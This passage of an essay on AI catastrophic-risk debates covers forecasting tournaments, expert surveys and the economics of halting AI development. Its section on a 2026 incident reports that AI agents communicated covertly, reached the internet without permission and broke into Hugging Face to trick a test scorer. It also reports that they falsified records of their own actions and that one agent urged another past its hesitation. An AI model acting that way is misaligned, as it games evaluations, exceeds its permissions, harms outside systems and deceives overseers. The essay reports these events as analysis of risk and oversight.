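Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show that some harms are much easier to trace to their cause than others. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually tell whose car it was. Cruise, which expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, but researchers still disagree about how much harm this does, and regulators have been slow to act. The slow disasters that Christiano and Kulveit describe look more like the social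 media example, because no single event would reveal the cause.

### The break-ins of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face is a better-documented test of whether people learn in time. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving one another messages in a shared software store, and got onto the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI saw signs of both late in the month |
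| 4–5 July | Crashed the store through heavy use | Security staff began repairs that later wiped the messages, without grasping what the messages meant |
| 8 July | Restored their message board and internet access | OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received an alert, traced the attack to its own agents and announced it |

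On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It found out three days later that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigators identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents could already produce the answers to their test. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. They also tampered with records of their own actions. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack gained them nothing.

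The warning in late May had much the same cause as the attack in July. Although OpenAI had about six weeks to act on the warning and had the evidence in its own records, it dealt with the security holes and the outage but not the behaviour behind them.

The response to the attack itself was much stronger. OpenAI locked away the model most responsible, delayed some training, isolated its test systems more strictly and used far more computing power to monitor agents' written reasoning. METR proposed that all AI companies log such incidents and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Matias and Zhang add that other developers soon found similar incidents of their own that they had not previously discovered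 or disclosed.

Governments can't learn from a minor AI failure until they hear about it, which can take months. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly hopeful. They think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. They argue that control methods that already existed would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, though controlling more capable agents will require better methods.

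They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model. The last mistake matters a lot for their original argument, which relied on harm coming mostly from deployment. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had not released, and slow adoption therefore did not protect Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor say that whether companies now change their behaviour is a test of how useful their framework is.

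The evidence for continuity suffers from selection bias, because people can count only the incidents they discover. OpenAI took a week to notice an attack by hundreds of agents that had left thousands of messages. If a more capable group had hidden its attack successfully, there would be no incident to study. The new monitoring also depends on agents writing down their real reasoning, and many safety researchers fear that agents will learn to reason covertly.

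Still, the agents in July communicated secretly, pooled their work and falsified records. A far more dangerous system might do the same, so lessons about preventing this behaviour should be useful later. The attack also revealed a weakness that a test of one agent might have missed. One agent recognised that it should not harm outside systems and paused, but another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rates the incidents Level 2 on a warning scale from 0 to 4.

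### Where the two sides agree

The joint statement in Asterisk dates from November 2025, before these incidents. In it, Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will behave roughly like a normal technology until it gets close to strong AGI. They expect that when AI automates one part of research, other parts will hold up progress. They also agree that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal at all, but they disagree about whether anyone can build it in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would slow its development, while the *AI 2027* group expects rapid progress once AI automates AI research.

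Several of their shared forecasts were modest. They expected that in early 2029 the world would still look basically as it did in 2025, and that AI would be unable to discover new science independently. The second forecast already looks wrong, at least for mathematics, where AI has since solved problems that had been open for decades. They also thought that AI would not be able to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days. The *AI 2027* group now expects an AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027. If strong AGI follows soon afterwards, Narayanan and Kapoor's view will have failed their own test.

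Both sides regard alignment as unsolved and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving today's systems control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions like these can keep working as AI improves, but the *AI 2027* group expects them to fail once AI is far enough beyond human ability, so it considers solving alignment essential.

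They also agree that a rapid improvement in AI would be especially dangerous if it happened in secret. They want companies to tell the public promptly about new capabilities, safety incidents and their methods for controlling models. OpenAI connected the strange activity on its own systems to the attack on Hugging Face within a day, and by then Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

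## What do surveys and forecasting tournaments say about the risk?

Researchers have also asked large numbers of people how likely a catastrophe is. The typical estimate is far below Evan Hubinger's 10% within a decade and Yudkowsky's near-certainty. But estimates vary widely depending on who is asked, which event the question describes and what deadline it sets.

### A tournament of forecasters and experts

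The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams, read one another's arguments and revised their forecasts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

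The organisers asked about "extinction", which meant that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000, and "catastrophe", which meant that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Perhaps no event in recorded history has killed that large a share of humanity that quickly, as Scott Alexander remarks in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The Black Death killed about 20% of the world's population, but it took decades.

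The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe of that size, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Alexander suggests this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

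Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did best at the second task tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. This could mean better forecasters see less danger, but Hadshar notes that superforecasters beat the experts at this task only when predicting other superforecasters, who are a small group and often discuss forecasts together.

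The experts were also an atypical group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as one of the main threats to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers cite these figures in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

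The same discussion describes a related survey of the public, whose estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when given as odds, such as one in a thousand, than as percentages. An employee of the institute expected this to affect practised forecasters less, but had no test results to support that.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts still thought extinction six times as likely as the superforecasters did, so most of their disagreement was about how dangerous AGI would be rather than when it would arrive, though only 23 experts answered.

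### What AI researchers answer

Grace and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 people in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers. They asked some respondents for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The question had no deadline, and it covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so the 5% isn't directly comparable with the tournament experts' 3%.

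Grace and colleagues also asked about outcomes as bad as extinction in several other ways. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the survey to effective altruism and reports critics' complaint that speculative dangers distract people from present ones, such as discrimination. This complaint concerns the survey's priorities and doesn't show that the researchers misreported their beliefs.

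AI researchers may not be experts on catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many of them are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. The researchers fell into two camps, those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent people may not be able to control.

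People who seek out the subject give much higher estimates. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of Grace and colleagues' question, and the median answer was in the 40–60% range. Few people who think the risk is negligible would attend such an event, so the result mostly reflects who chose to come.

### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), made up of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round from May and June 2026, in which the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100.

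The panel also considered two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030: a slow one, in which AI is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The experts' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. They wrote that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, though some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before a tenth of humanity had died. They made these forecasts before the attack on Hugging Face and before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so some may now think the rapid scenario more likely.

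The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The superforecasters were the most pessimistic of the three groups on this question, although they are often described as the optimists in this debate.

Other researchers use "catastrophic" for harms much smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. According to MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a harm could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or, for example, destroyed democratic norms. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks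 more than a 10% chance of doing such harm by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as usual. With practical precautions, five risks still exceeded 10%. Because the definitions differ, a report that experts see more than a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 can be as accurate as one that cites LEAP's 0.3%.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models make the forecasts. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the method, which takes the median forecast of four leading models, each from a different model family. Each week the models search the web, read sources and write a short justification, according to the project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). At launch AIRO's forecast was a 6% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, with individual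 models' forecasts ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. Harford later put the figure at under 5%.

| Event caused by AI | Who gave the forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 | No deadline: 5% | | |
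| Death of 10% of humanity | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Death of 10% of humanity | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Death of 10% of humanity | LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Death of 10% of humanity | AIRO models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In 2026, the LEAP experts rated catastrophe by 2100 less than half as likely as the tournament experts had, even though AI had advanced faster in the meantime than most forecasters expected. The difference is probably due more to the choice of experts than to experts changing their minds.

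The models' forecasts deserve some weight, since in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting test. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that this success may not carry over to questions about the distant future, where nobody has been able to test the models. AI forecasters also tend to underestimate AI, as humans do. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, such as Navier–Stokes, that year. The models also read the web before answering, so they may have picked up human forecasts there, in which case their agreement with people is not independent evidence.

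### Who had been more accurate?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the answers with what happened. On AI, both groups had expected too little:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH, the competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
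| Result on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts assigned about two and a half times as much probability to the actual results as the superforecasters did, but even the experts expected slower progress than occurred. Sarma and colleagues report a similar pattern in Jacob Steinhardt's contest, where superforecasters underestimated AI progress by the widest margins. The superforecasters were still doing so a year later, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

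Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Someone who expected rapid technological change in general would have done better on the AI questions but worse on the climate ones.

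The institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so those who were more worried about AI had been about as accurate as the others. This undermines the common argument for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% because they have the better record, but it doesn't support the experts' 3% either. The test was also weak, because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and individual forecasters on average did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change.

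### Looking for the cause of the disagreement

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, so in 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to work out why. The group, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, consisted of eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

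The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main reason they disagreed, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would probably close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Even if alarming evidence raised a sceptic's estimate tenfold, it would go from 0.12% to 1.2%, still far below the other group's 20%.

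The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger before they would trust a theoretical argument. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to such a demonstration than anything people had seen in 2023, although hiding one's cheating on a test is much easier than surviving a determined attempt at shutdown. The concerned participants cared more about how alignment research was going, so the same news could change the mind of only one group.

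The groups gave different headline numbers but similar answers to some other questions. Both gave a probability of about 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

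Koçak, Puranam and Truong reached a similar conclusion in *Why They Disagree* (2026) without bringing anyone together. They used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. For existential risk, the models compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find the premises on which each pair conflicted. Some conflicts follow from others, so the researchers separately counted the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

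| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether other AIs could help people recover from a failure. In principle, evidence could settle both questions.

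The podcast's guests are not a random sample of experts. Language models classified the arguments, though human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 they checked. More importantly, the arguments people give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. The Forecasting Research Institute found that one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

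### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024 and reissued it in October 2026, saying that the latest estimates are no more rigorous than the earlier ones. They object that a precise number makes a guess look like a measurement, and that governments may then act on it. They don't oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the forecasting panel LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable.

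They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. One is to use similar past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%. They say there are no similar cases for extinction by AI, because we can't learn from extinct animals or the Industrial Revolution whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

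A forecaster can instead rely on a tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because physics describes how asteroids move, but no one has a validated model of how AI would cause extinction. Carlsmith, for example, divides the question into six premises, but his probability for each is still a guess.

That leaves personal judgement, which people usually trust when the forecaster has a good record. But nobody can build up a record on events this rare. Suppose 2100 arrives and AI has not killed a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters gave that outcome a 97.87% chance and the AI experts gave it 88%, so it would favour the superforecasters by only

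$$\frac{1-0.0213}{1-0.12} \approx 1.11$$

to one. After 78 years of waiting, someone who had trusted the two groups equally would trust the superforecasters about 53% and the experts about 47%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, especially if some of them bear most of the burden. For instance, companies that benefit from freely available AI models could fairly ask why they should give them up because of a risk estimate that nobody can explain.

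The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who wrote *Prophecy* (2026), takes the wide spread of estimates as a sign of ignorance. Some of the spread arises instead because people often answer questions about different events and deadlines. But the tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their estimates of extinction risk still differed eightfold. At least one group must be badly wrong, though not necessarily both. Even if they had agreed, they could have made the same mistake, as forecasters did about AI's progress in mathematics.

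### Deciding without a number

Governments still have to decide what to do, and a decision can imply a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and prevent a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, the rule is worth its cost when

$$p \times 0.1 \times \$100\text{ trillion} > \$10\text{ billion}$$

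which means when *p* is above 0.1%. A government that weighs costs in this way and rejects the rule is treating the risk as smaller than that. Narayanan and Kapoor do something similar when they observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. That is sensible only if an invasion is very unlikely or nobody could do anything about it.

In this example, it wouldn't matter whether the superforecasters' 2.13% or the experts' 12% was closer to the truth, because both are far above 0.1%. Rough estimates can be good enough when a precaution is justified even at a low risk. But if a policy were justified only at a risk above 5%, the decision would depend on which group to believe, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would be much stronger. They could also reply that a government might reject a rule because it is unfair, so we couldn't infer the government's estimate of the risk from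 that decision.

Forecasters can partly answer the complaint about scoring by forecasting smaller disasters. Harford thinks we might learn something about larger risks from smaller losses of money or life, and AIRO includes such losses at many levels of damage. LEAP's experts predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly, or $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The FBI's next figures will be a first check on these predictions. A good record on cybercrime would be a reason to trust someone's forecasts of larger cyberattacks. It would be much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would try to take over, and the tournament has already shown that accuracy on one kind of question may be unrelated to beliefs about the other.

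If the estimates are unreliable, that includes the low ones. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million. Allowing for even a small chance of faulty reasoning would raise that figure many times over, as it would Thorstad's one in five million. The superforecasters had also given AI a 2.3% chance of winning the Olympiad gold that it won in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's critique therefore does not support Jensen Huang's view that the risk by 2030 is virtually nothing.

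Many of the sceptics in the 2023 project considered their own estimates worryingly high. When Hadshar and the institute asked the tournament's participants how they would divide another $10,000 among efforts to prevent human extinction, both the superforecasters and the experts gave the largest share to reducing the risk from AI.

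## Does uncertainty favour halting development or continuing it?

Two people can agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe and still disagree about whether companies should stop building more capable AI. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who might weigh security against innovation differently. A forecast also doesn't show how much a particular action would change the odds. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a halt might cut it to 2%, leave it at 10% or raise it.

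### When a halt is worth its cost

A halt is worth having if the expected loss it prevents is greater than what it costs:

$$\Delta P \times L > B + H$$

Here Δ*P* is the fall in the probability of catastrophe, *L* is the loss if it happens, *B* is the value of the benefits people forgo because AI arrives later, and *H* is any other harm the halt does, such as giving too much power to whoever enforces it.

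The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a worried reader puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and an unworried reader puts it at 1%. Both think a five-year halt would remove 40% of the risk, leaving 12% and 0.6%. Both value the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000 units, the forgone benefits at 20 and the other harms at 10. The first row of the table shows the result, and each other row changes one input.

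| Inputs | Loss prevented (worried) | Loss prevented (unworried) | Cost of the halt | Who should want a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80 | 4 | 30 | Only the worried reader |
| The halt removes only 10% of the risk | 20 | 1 | 30 | Neither |
| The loss is ten times as large | 800 | 40 | 30 | Both |
| The other harms are 70 instead of 10 | 80 | 4 | 90 | Neither |

The effect of a halt matters as much as the size of the risk. Even if the risk were estimated at 95%, a five-year halt would achieve nothing if researchers learned nothing useful in that time. A permanent halt would prevent the danger instead of postponing it, but people would also lose all the benefits of superintelligence.

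The third row could describe someone who counts the future generations that extinction would prevent. Counting them multiplies the loss from extinction, but not the harm to living people of getting new medicines five years late. But if the halt made some other permanent disaster more likely, counting future generations would also increase the harm from halting.

Uncertainty about the risk doesn't favour either side in this calculation. If the worried reader thinks a halt is as likely to lower the risk by 16 percentage points as to leave it unchanged, the average reduction is still 8 points and the decision is the same. Uncertainty matters more if people dislike gambling with very large stakes, or if they can learn something before committing themselves.

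In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. They distrust the probabilities and argue that restricting access to AI might make a catastrophe more likely, which would make Δ*P* negative. That is a good reason to distrust precise answers, but anyone who opposes a halt for this reason is also guessing at Δ*P*.

### What living people stand to gain

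The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching now gives people longer lives on average than never launching when

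$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which means when *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%.

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he wouldn't argue that this is the correct view or the one he holds overall. If future generations count, extinction would destroy far more than the remaining years of living people, and the 97% figure no longer follows.

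*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a very different threshold for a planner who is offered AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year. If the planner is fairly averse to risk, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is about 0.0028%, or one in 36,000. A less risk-averse planner would accept a much higher chance. The two thresholds differ mainly because Bostrom's simple model treats each extra year of life as equally valuable, whereas the cautious planner values extra wealth less as wealth grows.

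The more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later. Suppose living people have a probability *m* of dying in any year, and a launch would kill everyone with probability *p*. If nearly all the value comes from surviving a successful launch, another year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers *p* by more than

$$m(1-p)$$

Bostrom's 40 remaining years imply an *m* of 2.5%, so if *p* is 20%, the risk would have to fall by 2 percentage points a year. Joseph Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) uses actual deaths, about 60 million a year out of 8 billion people, which gives an *m* of 0.75% and a threshold of 0.6 points. Carlsmith's figure seems better for a delay of a few years, because the death rate among people now alive will rise to Bostrom's figure only as they age.

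Carlsmith also considers the survival of civilisation, assuming a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Across both calculations, he thinks delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by a minimum of between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on the calculation. He expects safety research to achieve that easily for several years, though perhaps not for decades. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that each year of alignment research might lower the risk by about 1%, which would justify waiting by Carlsmith's figures but not by Bostrom's.

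In Bostrom's timing models, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is shorter when safety research progresses very quickly, because a long wait is unnecessary, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little.

### When waiting teaches something

The chance to learn can make waiting worthwhile even when going ahead looks like a good bet. Suppose safe AI is worth 10 units, a catastrophe costs 100, and there is a 5% chance that the AI is dangerous. Going ahead now is worth

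$$0.95\times10-0.05\times100=4.5$$

Now suppose a delay reduces the value of safe AI to 8 but reveals whether the AI is dangerous. People would then launch it only if it were safe, giving an expected value of 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. If the delay revealed nothing and they launched anyway, the expected value would be 7.6 − 5 = 2.6. A test that never flagged a safe system as dangerous would have to catch at least 38% of dangerous ones to justify the delay.

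Learning more before launching an AI is valuable because a catastrophe is irreversible. If people could undo the damage, they could launch the AI, see what happened and switch it off. Delay also does irreversible harm, since some people die while they wait. Bostrom also warns that a moratorium meant to be brief could become permanent. He adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans when a system fails.

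*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes between learning by waiting, as when a side effect takes years to appear, and learning by doing, as when a larger system turns out to have a problem that smaller ones didn't. A complete halt to development allows only learning by waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar point about companies adopting AI. A company that waits can still choose later, but it learns nothing about how AI would work in its own business, whereas a company that runs a small pilot learns something about this at limited cost.

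Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress to come in the weeks or months after researchers first have AGI to study. He therefore often favours developing it quickly and then pausing before wide deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This approach depends on people being able to study the system safely before deployment, but the attack on Hugging Face came from an unreleased model.

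A pause can also be too short to help. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that must keep the danger below a fixed ceiling and still finish on time. In one scenario, even a pause that started immediately would need 35.5 months of learning to make resumed development safe enough, but the schedule allows only 12.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a middle course between halting development and continuing at full speed. In their model, nobody knows whether a technology is good or bad for society, and its scale can only increase. Companies gain more from success, or suffer less from failure, than everyone else, so they want to expand too fast. A regulator caps how far the technology can grow in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives society the best guaranteed result across all the ways companies might learn. A slower start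 also preserves the option of stopping later. They leave open where the cap should be and who should set it.

Writing in June 2026, they judged that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause had been premature, because people had learned a lot from continued development without significant harm. A month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. People learned from that attack too, but a more capable system might not leave them time to use what they learn.

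### The case for restraint

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, but on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that someone who can only guess fifty-fifty has far more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. The break-even condition supports them if the response is even modestly effective. In the earlier example, cutting the risk from 50% to 45% prevents an expected loss of 50 units, against a cost of 30. They still want people to understand the arguments, because governments that don't understand the danger are unlikely to choose an effective response.

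Scott Alexander argues from the size of the stake. In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he imagines a gambler with $1,000 who guesses coin flips correctly 75% of the time, and doubles the amount staked with each correct guess. Staking everything on each of five flips turns the $1,000 into about $7,600 on average, but there is a 76% chance of losing it all. The Kelly rule, which makes money grow fastest in the long run, is to stake a fraction

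$$f = 2p-1$$

of it on such a bet, where *p* is the chance of winning. Here that is half.

Alexander thinks that science and technology are excellent bets, but that people should never stake everything on a bet, even an excellent one. If they try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with a 50% chance of going badly, they will probably have some accidents and end up much better off. If they try ten like AI at the same odds, their chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024.

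The comparison is less convincing if refusing to bet is also dangerous. The gambler can keep the $1,000 by going home, but people who never build superintelligence still face nuclear war, pandemics and old age. Alexander agrees that it would be bleak if nobody ever tried to create AI and something else killed everyone a century or two later. He also accepts that every technology has some tiny chance of destroying the world, so his rule can't require zero risk. The rule works better as an argument for making smaller bets first.

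Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but wrote his essay in a personal capacity, makes the most detailed case for restraint. He observes that anyone who accepts that humanity might survive only by slowing down, but opposes slowing down, is planning to die in that situation. He wants governments and companies to develop the ability to halt AI development now, so that they can use it if the evidence gets worse. Suppose preparing means giving up 1 unit of benefit, and there is a 10% chance that a halt will later be worth 50 units. The option to halt is then worth 5 units on average, even though people will probably never use it.

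He prefers rules that apply at every stage of development over one long pause followed by an unrestricted race. Developers would have to show that the next system was safe enough before building it, and safety research would continue in the meantime. He warns against demanding a formal proof or near-universal agreement that AI is safe. Suppose the risk from AI had fallen to 1% and more research was lowering it by only 0.05 percentage points a year, while other existential risks were 0.1% a year and safe superintelligence would remove them. Further delay would then add more risk than it removed.

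Carlsmith concedes that restraint could do serious harm. He worries most about concentrated power, because an international halt might push all advanced AI into a single project or depend on one country's military dominance. Democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states, and the world would be exposed to other dangers for longer. A badly designed halt could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Chips and methods might also keep improving during the halt, so that AI would advance suddenly once it ended. He accepts that these harms could eventually outweigh the benefits of a halt even if a significant risk from AI remained.

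How long a halt must last depends on what people would do with the time. Carlsmith hopes AI can do much of the alignment research, so even a few extra years could help a lot. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make some people more intelligent than today's greatest geniuses and then have them solve alignment. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on improving biological brains, and he doubts a halt could last that long.

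### The case for going ahead

Too much caution has done great harm before. Alexander quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that campaigners in the 1970s and 1980s made nuclear power slow and expensive to build, which increased the use of fossil fuels and worsened climate change. Alexander agrees about nuclear power but thinks AI is different because a faulty AI might pretend to work well until it could do the most damage.

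Cowen (2023) argues that people who want to stop AI could not return to the stable world they imagine. Most living Americans have known an unusually calm world, with no radical technological change and with their country dominant. He thinks both conditions are ending, whatever happens with AI, so "there is no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table". In his view, people will face great uncertainty anyway, and building AI at least gives them something in return. AI could help with other existential risks and extend America's lead. If America waited, he argues, the world might have to solve a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem.

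Cowen is right that halting AI development wouldn't make the world safe. But even though the world will change anyway, it doesn't follow that it should change as fast as possible. His argument needs evidence that AI would remove more danger than it would add.

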